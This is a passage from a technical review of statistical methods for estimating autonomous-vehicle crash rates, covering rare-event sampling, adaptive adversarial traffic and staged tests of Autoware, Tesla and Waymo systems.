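| Don't brake unnecessarily | 20 | 0 | below 0.001 | 15 |
| Don't hold up traffic | 36 | 0 | below 0.001 | 47 |
| Don't drive faster than traffic on the left | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |

Splitting gave estimates close to the reference figures for the first three rules, though they varied a lot between repetitions. For the rarest violation, its estimate was about seven times the reference figure, which is itself uncertain because it rests on only about five violations. Innes and Ramamoorthy also found that discarding too few or too many runs per stage could leave every run with the same score, so the program had no basis for choosing between them.

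The comparison with simple random testing overstates the advantage of splitting. Splitting needs about 60 stages, or 1,500 partial reruns on top of the first 250 runs, to get down to a rate of 15 violations in 10,000. Simple random testing with 1,750 runs would have found three or four cases of unnecessary braking on average, rather than zero.

The cross-entropy method had 2,500 runs and did far worse. For the rule against holding up traffic, its sampler produced more violations from stage to stage, but the estimated probability of a violation fell to about 4 in a billion billion. Innes and Ramamoorthy think the sampler had concentrated on a small set of very unlikely failures.

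### What each method needs to know

| Method | What the tester must supply besides the natural distribution |
|---|---|
| Importance sampling with a fixed distribution | The location of every important failure region, and a formula for both probabilities of each case |
| Cross-entropy | A danger score, and a family of distributions flexible enough to cover the failures |
| Splitting | A danger score, and a way to make varied copies, such as restarting the simulator partway through a run |
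| Arief and colleagues' upper limit | Evidence that cases more extreme than a failure also fail |

Splitting seems the better choice when nobody knows where the failures are, because it needs the least advance knowledge. Both splitting and the cross-entropy method depend on a score that gets worse as failure approaches. A score based on distance to other vehicles would not guide either method to Apollo's stop-sign fault, in which the timing of a route change left the car stuck.

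Every method also needs an accurate natural distribution. If real drivers cut in at close range twice as often as the simulated ones, the estimated rate of the resulting crashes will be half what it should be, even if its reported error is small.

The methods are easiest to check on small problems. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses a simple cruise-control model in which one vehicle brakes behind another. It uses a Gaussian process to locate the failures and importance sampling to estimate their probability. The estimate quickly approached the true value of 0.00845, which came from 100 million simple runs. For most complete driving systems, that many simulations would take too much computing. Industry practitioners consulted for the review *From Research to Practice* (2026) reported already using techniques similar to splitting, but saw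 scenarios with many variables as a key limitation.

### A commercial truck

Until recently, researchers had tried rare-event methods mostly on simple driving models. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Stanford University and the trucking company Torc Robotics, applied two of these methods to a commercial system for driverless trucks. In each simulated run, another vehicle cut in ahead of the truck, with errors added to the truck's perception of that vehicle's position.

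The truck never collided in 2,000 simple random runs, whereas a standard research driver model collided in 40% of runs. By the $3/p$ rule, the truck's collision probability under the assumed errors is below 0.15%, with 95% confidence.

The researchers then trained adaptive stress testing and a second method, diffusion-based failure sampling, on 1,000 runs each. The second method trains a neural network to generate sequences of position errors, keeps the most dangerous 30% and trains the network again on those. In 300 further runs of each method, stress testing produced collisions in 95% of runs and the diffusion method in 3%, or nine runs. But the diffusion method's collisions were much more probable under the assumed errors, which made them more useful to engineers. The truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid four of the nine, and Warner and colleagues attributed the other five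 to the planner.

Neither method gave a crash rate. To calculate one from the nine collisions, Warner and colleagues would need to know the importance weight of each run and how often real sensors make such errors. They deliberately assumed an upper limit on the errors instead of measuring them, so even a correctly weighted result would describe a truck whose sensors only just met the specification.

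## Traffic that adapts to the car during the test

The few manoeuvres whose probabilities a tester should change depend on the tested car's position and speed, so the simulator has to pick them during the run.

Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, built motorway traffic that adapts to the tested car. Nearly all the background vehicles behave like ordinary drivers nearly all the time, but occasionally one becomes much more likely to do something dangerous to the tested car. This kind of traffic is called a naturalistic and adversarial driving environment (NADE).

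### Building ordinary traffic

The driving data came from instrumented cars in Michigan. Feng and colleagues kept only motorway driving in daylight, on dry roads and at 20 to 40 metres per second, which left over 186 million data points and about 14,000 lane changes. They sorted these by situation, such as following another vehicle or changing lanes with a vehicle alongside. For each situation they counted how often drivers chose each of 33 manoeuvres: a left lane change, a right lane change, or one of 31 rates of acceleration and braking.

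In the simulator, every background vehicle picks a manoeuvre at random once a second, according to how often each manoeuvre occurs in the data for its current situation. Over about 20,000 kilometres of simulated driving, the vehicles' speeds and the gaps between them closely matched those in the data. The model is still crude in places, because vehicles choose independently of one another and every lane change takes exactly one second.

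Realistic speeds and gaps don't guarantee a realistic number of crashes, so Liu and colleagues add human error in their 2026 version. At each step, a simulated driver may fail to notice one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. They then adjust the probability of each kind of error, by at most a factor of two per round, until the mix of crash types resembles the real one. The close match they report between simulated and recorded crash types is partly a result of this fitting, so it is weaker evidence than a match they had not aimed for.

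### Choosing the vehicle and the manoeuvre

Once a second, the program in the 2021 study does the following:

1. For each vehicle near the tested car, it looks up the natural probability of every manoeuvre.
2. It estimates the chance that each manoeuvre would lead to a crash with the tested car.
3. It multiplies the two numbers to get the manoeuvre's criticality.
4. It adds up the criticalities for each vehicle and selects the vehicle with the highest total. If every total is zero, all the vehicles drive normally for that second.
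5. It draws the selected vehicle's manoeuvre from a new distribution and everyone else's from the natural one.

In symbols, the criticality of manoeuvre $u$ in traffic situation $s$ is

$$V(u \mid s) = P(u \mid s)\,P(\text{crash} \mid s, u)$$

and the selected vehicle's new distribution is

$$q(u \mid s) = \varepsilon\,P(u \mid s) + (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{V(u \mid s)}{C(s)}, \qquad C(s) = \sum_u V(u \mid s)$$

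With probability $\varepsilon$ the vehicle behaves naturally, and otherwise it picks a manoeuvre in proportion to criticality. (Liu and colleagues describe the same weighted average in 2026, but the formula they print lacks the first term and sets $\varepsilon$ to 3,000, so its probabilities add up to 3,000 instead of 1.)

Suppose the selected vehicle is a van in the left-hand lane, slightly ahead of the tested car. The table uses invented probabilities and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.5. Hard braking by the van carries a small risk because the tested car might be about to move into the left-hand lane behind it.

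| Van's manoeuvre | Natural probability | Chance of a crash | Criticality | New probability | Importance weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts in | 0.2% | 1% | 0.00002 | 40.1% | 0.005 |
| Brakes hard in its lane | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.000005 | 10.25% | 0.049 |
| Anything else | 99.3% | 0 | 0 | 49.65% | 2 |

The cut-in is now 200 times as likely as in real traffic. If it ends in a crash, that crash gets a weight of 0.005, multiplied by the weights from any earlier critical moments in the same run.

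Multiplying by the natural probability rules out the stranger crashes that failure searches produce. Reversing along the motorway would be very dangerous, but no driver in the data did this, so its criticality is zero.

The chance of a crash is the hard part to estimate, because it depends on how the tested car will respond, and the tester usually can't see inside its software. Feng and colleagues use a surrogate model to stand in for the car, combining two standard research models, one for following other vehicles and one for changing lanes. A learning program took about 20 minutes on a desktop computer to run the car-following model through many encounters and find out which ones end in a crash. For lane changes, the main program looks one second ahead, considers each combination of moves by the two vehicles, and averages the resulting risks.

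### Savings in short runs

Feng and colleagues tested two simulated cars on 400-metre stretches of motorway. They stopped when the confidence interval for the crash rate narrowed to 30% either side of the estimate. The car built from standard driving models needed 87,400 tests in adaptive traffic and 43.9 million in ordinary simulated traffic, about 500 times as many. The car trained by reinforcement learning needed 23,200 in adaptive traffic and 141 million in ordinary traffic, about 6,000 times as many. The adaptive traffic changed only 1.7% of the manoeuvres made near the first car and 1.5% of those near the second.

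The size of the reduction in tests is uncertain. When Feng and colleagues repeated the tests ten times at each of three values of $\varepsilon$, the second car needed an average of 2,270 to 9,400 tests, which would be 15,000 to 62,000 times fewer. One possible reason is that testing stops too early when no heavily weighted crash has appeared, because the interval then looks narrower than it should.

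The method would also work poorly on long journeys. Around the first car, the program changed about 6.5 manoeuvres per mile, or fewer than two in a 400-metre test. With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.5, each critical moment that does not affect the result roughly doubles the variance of the estimate. A 25-kilometre trip would include about 100 such moments, and doubling the variance 100 times would make the estimate useless.

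### Dense reinforcement learning

Much of the same team addressed this problem in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023), which replaced the fixed $\varepsilon$ with a neural network. At each critical moment, the network sets the probability of the dangerous manoeuvre anywhere between 0.1% and 99.9%. If it usually sets this probability to 1%, an ordinary manoeuvre at those moments has a weight of at most about 1.01, and the weights of 100 such manoeuvres multiply to less than 3. The network can then use high probabilities only where they are worth the extra variance.

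During training, each crash gives the network a penalty that grows with the crash's importance weight. The network can reduce that weight by making the crash happen more often, so the penalty steers it towards crashes that are relatively common in real traffic.

Ordinary reinforcement learning fails here because of the curse of rarity. Dense reinforcement learning removes uncritical moments from the training data. In theory, a moment is uncritical if no action by the surrounding vehicles would change the chance of a crash. In practice, Feng and colleagues use the criticality score to identify these moments.

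Dense training then connects the remaining moments. In one simulated crash, a vehicle cut in and made the tested car brake. That gave another vehicle the opportunity to change lanes 2.8 seconds later, which led to the crash. Between the cut-in and the lane change were 28 uncritical steps. Ordinary training passes credit for the crash back through all 28, using estimates of each step's value that start as random numbers. Dense training treats the cut-in and the lane change as consecutive steps, so the credit reaches the cut-in directly.

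To test whether the filter helps, Feng and colleagues trained eight surrounding vehicles to cause as many crashes as possible. The filter removed 80.5% of the runs entirely and 99.3% of all steps. The vehicles learned to cause crashes when the filter was used, but training made no progress without it.

Training for an accurate crash rate can also fail if the network being trained controls the traffic that produces its training data. The network is penalised only for crashes that occur, so it can improve its score by never producing the crashes that are hardest to estimate. When Feng and colleagues tried this, tests in the resulting traffic underestimated the car's crash rate. They fixed the problem by collecting all the training data under a fixed rule, in which the selected vehicle makes the dangerous manoeuvre with a probability of 1%.

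The table compares the number of tests needed for an interval of 30% either side.

| Road and length of each test | Ordinary simulated traffic | Trained traffic | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Two-lane motorway, 4 km | 29 million | 13,000 | 2,200 times |
| Three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |

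The method therefore still works on trips of 25 kilometres, but longer tests don't reduce the total distance. The three motorway results each correspond to between 36,000 and 52,000 simulated kilometres.

In the 400-metre tests, crashes were about 20,000 times as common in the trained traffic as in ordinary traffic, but the number of tests needed fell by a factor of only 2,100. Because of the uneven weights, the trained traffic needed nearly 300 crashes to reach this precision at 90% confidence, while ordinary testing needs about 30. The factor of 2,100 also leaves out the simulations used to train the traffic, which ran on 500 processor cores. Retraining for every new car would offset part of the gain, but Feng and colleagues found that traffic trained on one simulated car also gave an accurate estimate for another, about 1,000 times faster than ordinary testing.

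The weighted results also agreed with 234 million tests in ordinary traffic on the crash rate, the types of crash and the speed differences at impact. At the ordinary crash rate, that many tests contain only about 37 crashes, which is enough to check the overall rate to within about 27% but includes only a handful of each type.

### Track tests with virtual traffic

Feng and colleagues next put a real car into the trained traffic. They fitted a Lincoln MKZ with an older version of Autoware, the software that Liu and colleagues tested in 2026. The car drove on a 4-kilometre motorway loop at the American Center for Mobility in Michigan and on Mcity, the University of Michigan's urban test track. The other vehicles existed only in a simulator, which received the real car's position by radio and sent back the positions of the virtual traffic, with an average delay of 33 milliseconds.

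This let a real car brake and steer in response to dangerous driving without anyone getting hurt. The simulator sent the other vehicles' positions directly to Autoware by radio. Feng and colleagues also drew the virtual vehicles into the car's camera images, but Autoware relied on the radio data for its driving decisions. The tests therefore covered Autoware's planning and the car's physical response, but not Autoware's ability to detect other vehicles.

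The crash-rate estimate reached the 30% interval after 156 tests on the motorway loop and 117 at Mcity. Feng and colleagues estimate that ordinary traffic would have required 25 million and 21 million tests, or about 160,000 and 180,000 times as many. The upper end of their headline range, 1,000 to 100,000 times faster, comes from these results, and the lower end comes from the simulations.

The larger figure needs more caution. It must be a calculation, since nobody drove 25 million laps of the track, which would be 100 million kilometres. It is presumably based on the crash rate estimated from the 156 tests, which would be about 1.2 crashes per million laps, given 30 crashes in 25 million tests. If the 156 tests missed a common kind of failure, the true rate is higher, so ordinary testing would need fewer laps and the saving would be smaller.

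The traffic was also simpler than in the simulations. Feng and colleagues expected their data-based traffic to still require around 10,000 laps, too many for a university team, so they switched to standard driving models with some randomness added. The track results therefore show that the equipment works with a real car and that the estimate stabilizes quickly in simplified traffic. They don't give Autoware's crash rate on real roads or show that a track test with realistic traffic would need only 150 laps.

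So few tests can also miss unexpected failures. Even if every crash had the same weight, reaching the 30% interval in 156 tests would take about 25 virtual crashes, or one in every six laps. A failure that the trained traffic provokes once in 1,000 laps would probably not appear, however common it is in real traffic.

### The surrogate gap

All this depends on the surrogate model predicting which situations will be dangerous for the tested car. If the surrogate would never crash in some situation, that situation has a criticality of zero, and the background vehicles drive normally. The tested car can still crash there, but no more often than in ordinary traffic, so a test of ordinary length will almost certainly miss the crash and underestimate the crash rate.

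Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, using a simulated scenario in which the tested car is overtaking two vehicles and the rear one may pull out to overtake the one ahead of it. When they built the adversarial traffic from a surrogate that drove more cautiously than the tested car, the estimate failed to reach the true crash rate.

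Their remedy, called AdaTE, starts with three surrogates that drive normally, aggressively and cautiously. Mixing the surrogates' predictions in equal parts gave the right crash rate for all three cars tested. But an equal mix isn't tailored to any particular car, so AdaTE adjusts the proportions as it learns how the tested car behaves.

To do this, it starts short simulated tests in situations that at least one surrogate finds dangerous. It favours manoeuvres where the tested car's estimated crash risk differs most from the mix's prediction, along with manoeuvres it has rarely tried. From the results it builds up its own estimate $Q$ of the crash risk after each manoeuvre. It then chooses the shares $\alpha_1, \alpha_2, \alpha_3$ that bring the mix closest to this estimate:

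$$\min_{\alpha} \; \frac{1}{2}\sum_{(s,u)} \Big[ Q(s,u) - \sum_{j=1}^{3} \alpha_j\, Q_j(s,u) \Big]^2 \quad \text{with } \alpha_j \ge 0 \text{ and } \sum_j \alpha_j = 1$$

Here $Q_j$ is the risk according to surrogate $j$, and the sum runs over the situations and manoeuvres tried so far. Once the shares settle, AdaTE holds them constant and begins the tests that measure the crash rate.

| Tested car | Ordinary traffic | Equal shares | Adjusted shares |
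|---|---|---|---|
| Standard driving model | 123 million tests | 4.46 million | 2.78 million |
| Same model with other settings | 70 million | 1.94 million | 1.52 million |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 157 million | 5.74 million | 3.67 million |

Adjusting the surrogates' shares cut the number of tests by 22% to 38%. The adjustment itself took 35,000 to 49,000 extra tests, far fewer than it saved. The first car was identical to one of the surrogates, and AdaTE correctly gave that surrogate a share of 95%. The method still needs millions of tests, which is feasible only in simulation.

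AdaTE can change how much weight it gives to its surrogates' weaknesses but can't add a weakness that none of them has. Yang and colleagues' convergence proof assumes that any situation dangerous for the tested car is also dangerous for at least one surrogate. A tester can't confirm this without already knowing where the car fails. All the surrogates here modelled how drivers keep their distance, so no mix of them would point to a fault like Apollo's at the stop sign. Three varied surrogates are clearly safer than one, but testers could still easily miss failures specific to the car's software.

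### Retraining the failure predictor

A tester could instead let the predictions themselves change, so that they can include failures no surrogate had. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, propose a method for this called IRTest. It defines the surrogate gap as the difference between the true probability of failure from a given starting situation and the predicted one, and tries to shrink the gap as results arrive:

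1. Train a neural network on the surrogate's past results to predict the probability of failure from a starting situation.
2. Draw a situation from the naturalistic distribution. With probability $\varepsilon$, test it whatever the prediction. Otherwise, keep drawing until the predicted probability of failure exceeds a threshold.
3. Run the test and record whether the system failed.
4. After every 5,000 tests, train the network on the recorded results for two passes through the data.
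5. Repeat, in these experiments up to 150,000 tests.

Yang and colleagues tried IRTest on three simulated tasks, none of which involved driving. In one game, three agents had to reach landmarks without colliding. In another, three predators had to catch their prey in time. In the third task, a two-legged robot had to walk over pits and stumps without falling.

The table shows how the predictor changed when $\varepsilon$ was 0.2 and the threshold was 0.5. Average precision measures how well the predictor ranks situations by danger. A score of 1 means that every failing situation ranks above every safe one.

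| Task | Average precision | Share of flagged situations that fail | Share of failing situations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching landmarks | 0.119 → 0.592 | 14% → 64% | 37% → 51% |
| Catching prey | 0.081 → 0.156 | 6% → 25% | 56% → 24% |
| Walking robot | 0.182 → 0.267 | 17% → 35% | 41% → 27% |

Retraining made the flags more reliable in all three tasks, so a tester would waste fewer runs. But in two of the three, the predictor missed more failures than before, because it had learned to recognise one group of failures well and stopped flagging many of the others. Retraining therefore helps testers who want examples to fix, but in those two tasks it makes the predictor worryingly less useful for finding out which failures remain.

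Drawing some tests at random limits this narrowing. When Yang and colleagues drew half the tests at random, the predictor flagged 42% of failures in the prey-catching task and 45% in the walking-robot task. When they set $\varepsilon$ to zero, so that the predictor chose every test, those shares fell to 10% and 4%.

When testing is expensive, a second version of IRTest works more like AdaTE. It combines three predictors and adjusts how much each contributes, using importance weights to correct for the oversampling of dangerous situations. After 10,000 tests, its average precision in the landmark game was 0.541, compared with 0.213 for the retraining version. The gains in the other two tasks were smaller. However, the program mainly had to identify the most reliable predictor, because one of the three had learned from the tested system itself, and a tester with a new car would have no such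 predictor.

Yang and colleagues also say that their sampling rule guarantees 100% coverage of the failure states, because some tests always come from the naturalistic distribution, but this is true only with unlimited tests. Suppose a failure has a natural probability of one in a million and the predictor rates it as safe. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, each test has a one in five million chance of including it, so all 150,000 tests together have a 3% chance. By the $3/p$ rule, a 95% chance would take 15 million tests, five times as many as simple random testing needs. The rule finds expected failures faster, but it delays the discovery of unexpected ones.

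Even unlimited tests would not reach every failure state, because the situations in these tasks vary continuously and the chance of drawing any exact one is zero. The guarantee applies to regions with a nonzero natural probability, and testers cannot use it to tell when they have found the last one.

### Comparing one car with another

If the traffic responds to each car, no two cars go through the same test, so they can't be compared by the number of crashes during testing. The reinforcement-learning car in the 2021 study crashed in 4.6% of its tests in the adversarial traffic, but its estimated crash rate in ordinary traffic was one per 1.54 million miles, about a third of the other car's rate.

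The weighted crash rates of two cars can in principle be compared, even if the program chose different manoeuvres for each, because both rates are estimates for the same ordinary traffic. Two opinion polls can likewise measure the same population with different samples. The comparison requires the same model of ordinary traffic for both cars, the same roads and weather, and enough tests. If each estimate has a margin of error of 30% either way, a threefold difference between the cars is clear, but a 20% difference could easily be chance.

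The surrogate gap makes the comparison less fair than it appears from the formulas. Suppose two cars each crash twice per million miles, and the surrogate shares all of the first car's weaknesses but only half of the second's. A test of ordinary length would give an estimate of about two crashes per million miles for the first car and one for the second, so the second car would look twice as safe because its faults are more unusual.

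Liu and colleagues argue that their test is fair because it needs no knowledge of any car's software. This prevents a company from gaining an advantage by revealing or withholding its code. But they predict danger with a model of a human driver, so their traffic will be better at exposing cars that fail in the ways people do. Using identical traffic for every car wouldn't help, because a fixed surrogate caused the problem in Yang and colleagues' overtaking tests. Adapting the traffic to each car is probably fairer, provided that the tester gives every car the same range of surrogates and the same number of tests for adapting.

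Testers could also replay the situations in which one car crashed, putting the other car in its place. The surrounding vehicles should still react to the car being tested, since fixed paths would bring back the problems of log replay. If the second car crashes in many of these situations but its own test never produced them, its estimated crash rate is probably too low.

Developers can also train their cars in a published test, and the code for both the 2021 and the 2023 traffic is public. A car tuned to survive that traffic may have fewer failures of the kinds the surrogate predicts but just as many of other kinds, so its score would improve more than its safety. An assessor could keep some surrogates secret and replace them regularly, but companies would then find it harder to check or dispute a result.

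## Staged tests of complete driving systems

A staged test puts a driving system through encounters that the tester arranges, in simulation or on a closed track. Liu and colleagues tested Autoware.Universe in both scripted cases and adaptive traffic. They first published the results in May 2025 and revised them in October 2026. Autoware passed on 6 of 14 driving skills in the scripted cases. In adaptive traffic, it crashed an estimated 3.01 times per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate they used for comparison.

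Most of the researchers work at the University of Michigan, and the US Department of Transportation and the National Science Foundation paid for part of the work. Outsiders can check much of it, because Autoware is open-source and Liu and colleagues published their test code and data with the 2025 version. The team is independent of Autoware, but it designed the test and wrote the simulator, so another group would have to repeat the trial to check the method itself.

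### Fourteen driving skills

In most of the scripted cases, Autoware met one other road user, which followed a fixed plan. Liu and colleagues chose 783 cases by difficulty, using the confidence formula described earlier, and ran each one three times. Autoware passed a skill only if no run testing that skill ended in a collision.

| Skill | Cases, 2026 | Runs with a collision, 2026 | Cases with a collision, 2025 |
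|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to a cut-in | 36 | 0% | 14 of 46 |
| Follow the vehicle ahead | 40 | 0% | 0 of 40 |
| Respond to a vehicle drifting over from the next lane | 36 | 0% | 7 of 46 |
| Respond to an oncoming vehicle drifting over | 51 | 71.2% | 51 of 51 |
| Respond to a vehicle turning left | 99 | 55.6% | 21 of 57 |
| Turn left across oncoming traffic | 91 | 2.6% | 0 of 53 |
| Respond to a vehicle turning right | 72 | 2.8% | 39 of 72 |
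| Turn right | 37 | 32.4% | 11 of 37 |
| Respond to a pedestrian away from a crossing | 33 | 78.8% | 26 of 33 |
| Respond to a pedestrian at a crossing | 50 | 0% | 0 of 50 |
| Join a roundabout | 40 | 6.7% | 0 of 40 |
| Respond to a vehicle joining a roundabout | 74 | 45.9% | 55 of 74 |
| Respond to a stopped vehicle partly blocking the lane | 84 | 0% | 0 of 84 |
| Respond to a traffic light | 40 | 0% | 0 of 40 |

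Autoware passed six of the 14 skills in both the 2025 and 2026 versions of the test, but not the same six. In 2026 it passed the cut-ins and the vehicles drifting over from the next lane, which it had failed in 2025, but it failed two skills that it had passed before. When a vehicle turned right in front of it, Autoware collided in 39 of 72 cases in 2025 and 3 of 72 in 2026. Liu and colleagues changed the number of cases for some skills, but they don't explain why the results differ so much. The score evidently depends on details of the set-up, so comparing it with another car's score would be unwise unless both cars took exactly the same version of the test.

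Autoware did not steer away in any of the 153 runs in which an oncoming vehicle drifted into its lane. It only braked, if it responded at all, and 109 runs ended in a collision. In 24 of the other 44 runs, the test ended while the vehicles were still about 10 metres or more apart. Of the remaining 129 runs, 84% ended in a collision.

Autoware avoided every pedestrian at a marked crossing, where it always began to brake within 1.5 seconds. Away from a crossing, it took up to 3.1 seconds to begin braking and hit the pedestrian in 26 of 33 runs (79%), including 21 of the 27 that Liu and colleagues rated low risk. The car was travelling at only 5 metres per second (18 km/h). In five of the seven runs without a collision, the car passed before the pedestrian reached its path. In the other two, it started about 25 metres away.

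Some of the collisions would have been hard to avoid. In 63 of the 165 collisions with a left-turning vehicle, that vehicle started turning when Autoware was at most 1.3 metres from the area where their paths crossed, which was too close for braking to help. Liu and colleagues presumably kept these cases because their difficulty ratings also count accelerating as a way to escape.

Chance also affected the results. In one case with a right-turning vehicle, Autoware braked in two runs and avoided a collision, but in a third run it didn't brake and collided. The starting time-to-collision differed by no more than 0.03 seconds between the three runs.

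### What counted as a pass

A pass means only that Autoware didn't touch anything. It passed the traffic-light skill even though all 98 of its stops ended beyond the stop line, by up to 1.61 metres. It also passed the stopped-vehicle skill, although in a third of those runs it drove past without stopping and once left a gap of 24 centimetres.

The clean result for cut-ins doesn't show that Autoware can brake at 5 metres per second squared when it has to. Its average braking was between 1.65 and 2.07 metres per second squared in every run, however much the situation required. This was usually enough, because only two runs needed more than 2. Yet Liu and colleagues had rated at least 43 of the runs high risk, a level that starts at 4.41 metres per second squared. They calculate the rating before the run and the required braking from what happened during it, and they don't explain why the two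 differ.

Liu and colleagues also graded how cautiously Autoware drove and put 81% of the cut-in runs in the two most cautious categories. After a cut-in, Autoware took about 14 to 15 seconds to regain 90% of its earlier speed, which they count as normal. This delay could be a problem for a driver behind, but the scripted cut-ins did not include a following vehicle.

### About 3,500 simulated laps

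The second half of the trial did include following traffic. Autoware drove laps of a simulated copy of Mcity, the university's test track, which has three roundabouts and six junctions with traffic lights. The background vehicles used the adversarial method described in the previous section. Each lap ended when Autoware crashed or completed the route. The whole test took 936 hours on several cloud servers.

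*TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the simulator, describes a crash in which a car driven by Autoware braked to a complete stop after another vehicle cut in. When that vehicle had gone, the Autoware car pulled away so slowly that the vehicle behind ran into it. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the driver behind was mainly to blame, but a car that restarts faster would be more likely to avoid such crashes. In a scripted cut-in test with only two vehicles, the car would have passed by making the same stop.

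The fault that left Autoware stuck at a small roundabout involved no crash. When an entering vehicle edged slightly into its way, Autoware planned a new path to leave more room, but this triggered an error and the car stayed where it was. Liu and colleagues reported the fault to Autoware's developers and say the developers' fix solved it.

The scripted roundabout cases would probably have missed this fault, partly because it depended on the exact position of the other vehicle. Each case also ends once a collision is no longer possible, so a car that gets stuck without touching anything passes. The crash rate would not have revealed the fault either, because Liu and colleagues left out laps in which Autoware got stuck, so someone had to look at what the car did during the lap.

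They describe two more faults. Autoware did not slow down for aggressive drivers who were about to take its right of way, and reacted only once they were in its path. It also stopped in the middle of a left turn on a green light because its prediction software took no account of traffic lights and predicted that a vehicle on the crossing road would drive through a red one. The developers had already listed this second problem in Autoware's manual.

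Leaving out laps also makes the crash rate harder to interpret. Sun and colleagues reported about 6,000 laps and 4.16 crashes per thousand miles, apparently from the same 936 hours of testing. If the later figure of 3,500 laps is what remained after the researchers removed abnormal ones, they removed about two in five. None of the papers explains the difference. A car stuck on a real roundabout is a hazard even if nobody hits it straight away, so a lap in which the car gets stuck should count as some kind of failure.

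### Is it really 1,000 times the human rate?

The comparison uses a human rate of 3.00 crashes per million miles, from Michigan's crash records. (Sun and colleagues had used 1.86, which made Autoware about 2,000 times worse than people.) But the simulator and the state count crashes differently.

Michigan records a crash only if it causes death, injury or at least $1,000 of property damage. In the scripted half of the trial, any contact counts as a collision. For the laps, Liu and colleagues mention no minimum damage, and their mildest category of crash starts at a speed difference of zero. Some of Autoware's crashes may therefore be bumps that a human driver would never have reported. Kalra and Paddock cited an estimate that 60% of crashes go unreported. If that holds in Michigan, drivers there have about 7.5 crashes per million miles, and Autoware's rate is about 400 times theirs.

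The two rates may also count crashes differently. If two cars each drive one mile and then hit each other, there has been one crash in two miles of traffic, but each car has had one crash in one mile. Autoware's rate is per car, because it includes every crash that one car was in. The Michigan rate may be per mile of traffic, though Liu and colleagues don't specify. In 2024 the state had 288,880 crashes involving 485,133 motor vehicles, or about 1.7 vehicles per crash (Michigan Traffic Crash Facts, 2025). Adjusting for this as well would raise the human rate to about 12.6 crashes per million miles and lower the ratio to about 240.

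Comparing Autoware with the simulated human drivers has the same problem. The researchers tuned those drivers to match the state's records, so the simulated rate has the same gaps as the recorded one.

The roads also differ. The Michigan figure covers the whole state, including motorways, which usually have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, whereas Autoware drove one low-speed urban loop.

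Another simplification favoured Autoware. Liu and colleagues bypassed its perception software and gave it the exact positions of other road users and the colour of the traffic lights, so the tests covered the complete planner but not perception. The estimate therefore leaves out every crash that Autoware would have had because it overlooked a cyclist or misread a light.

The figure of 1,000 is rough, but Autoware still looks hundreds of times worse than human drivers on this route. A fairer count would matter much more for a car whose crash rate was close to human drivers'.

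### Ten passes by a Tesla

Liu and colleagues also tested a Tesla Model 3 on the real Mcity track. The car ran version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance software, which a human driver must supervise. Unlike Autoware in the simulator, the Tesla had to detect everything with its own sensors.

The researchers used a dummy car and a dummy child, each mounted on a low robotic platform that a real car can drive over without damage. The platforms used position data from a satellite receiver on the Tesla to start moving at the right moment. The Tesla received no information from the test equipment. In five cases the dummy car turned left across the Tesla's path, and in the other five the dummy child crossed the road somewhere other than at a pedestrian crossing. The Tesla was travelling at about 20 miles per hour and passed all ten cases.

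If the ten cases are random draws from some larger set, the highest failure rate $p$ that is still compatible with ten passes at 95% confidence is given by

$$(1-p)^{10} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26$$

Ten passes are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 26%, and five passes for a single skill are consistent with a rate of up to 45%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 299 passes in a row.

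However, the researchers chose the cases to include at least one at every level of risk for each skill, within the limits of their time and equipment, rather than drawing them at random. Ten cases chosen this way may well be harder than ten typical encounters, but their results cannot give a failure rate for ordinary traffic.

Ten cases can still rule out a very bad system. Autoware collided in 55.6% and 78.8% of its simulated runs testing the same two skills. A car with those collision rates would have less than one chance in 100,000 of passing five cases of each. This isn't a proper comparison, because the Tesla faced different cases and drove faster, but luck alone is unlikely to explain its result. Liu and colleagues present the track tests only as a demonstration that outsiders can test a commercial car without the maker's help. Another team could repeat them with the same equipment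 but would have trouble finding a Tesla that still runs the same software.

Liu and colleagues also drove a real Lincoln MKZ with Autoware around the track among virtual vehicles, much as Feng and colleagues had done in 2023, and again bypassed the perception software. In one of the crashes, a virtual vehicle ran a red light and the Lincoln braked but hit it. They found the crashes consistent with those in the simulator, but they don't give the number of laps or a crash rate, so the track test only weakly supports the simulated figure.

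### Waymo's reconstructions of fatal crashes

Waymo's researchers have published two designs for staged tests, both of which they ran in the company's simulator. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) describe the older one in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes within an Autonomous Vehicle Operating Domain*. It starts from fatal crashes between 2008 and 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo was running driverless taxis. They included all 72 crashes that they could reconstruct, that involved a passenger vehicle, and that happened in places Waymo had mapped.

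For each crash, the researchers worked out from police records how the vehicles had moved before the impact. They then simulated the crash with Waymo's driving system in place of one of the human drivers. In 52 simulations, the system replaced the driver who had started the conflict, for example by running a red light. In the other 39, it replaced the driver who had to respond.

| Driver replaced | Simulations | Crash avoided | Crash less severe | Outcome much the same |
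|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one who started the conflict | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| The one who had to respond | 39 | 32 (82%) | 4 (10%) | 3 (8%) |

In the three simulations where the outcome stayed much the same, another vehicle hit the car from behind.

Including every suitable crash is a strength, because Waymo could not pick the ones its system handled well. Many of the crashes in the first row began when a human driver broke a traffic light or speed limit, and a car that obeys these rules will not start a conflict that way. The perfect score there is therefore less surprising than it seems, and the second row is a better test of skill.

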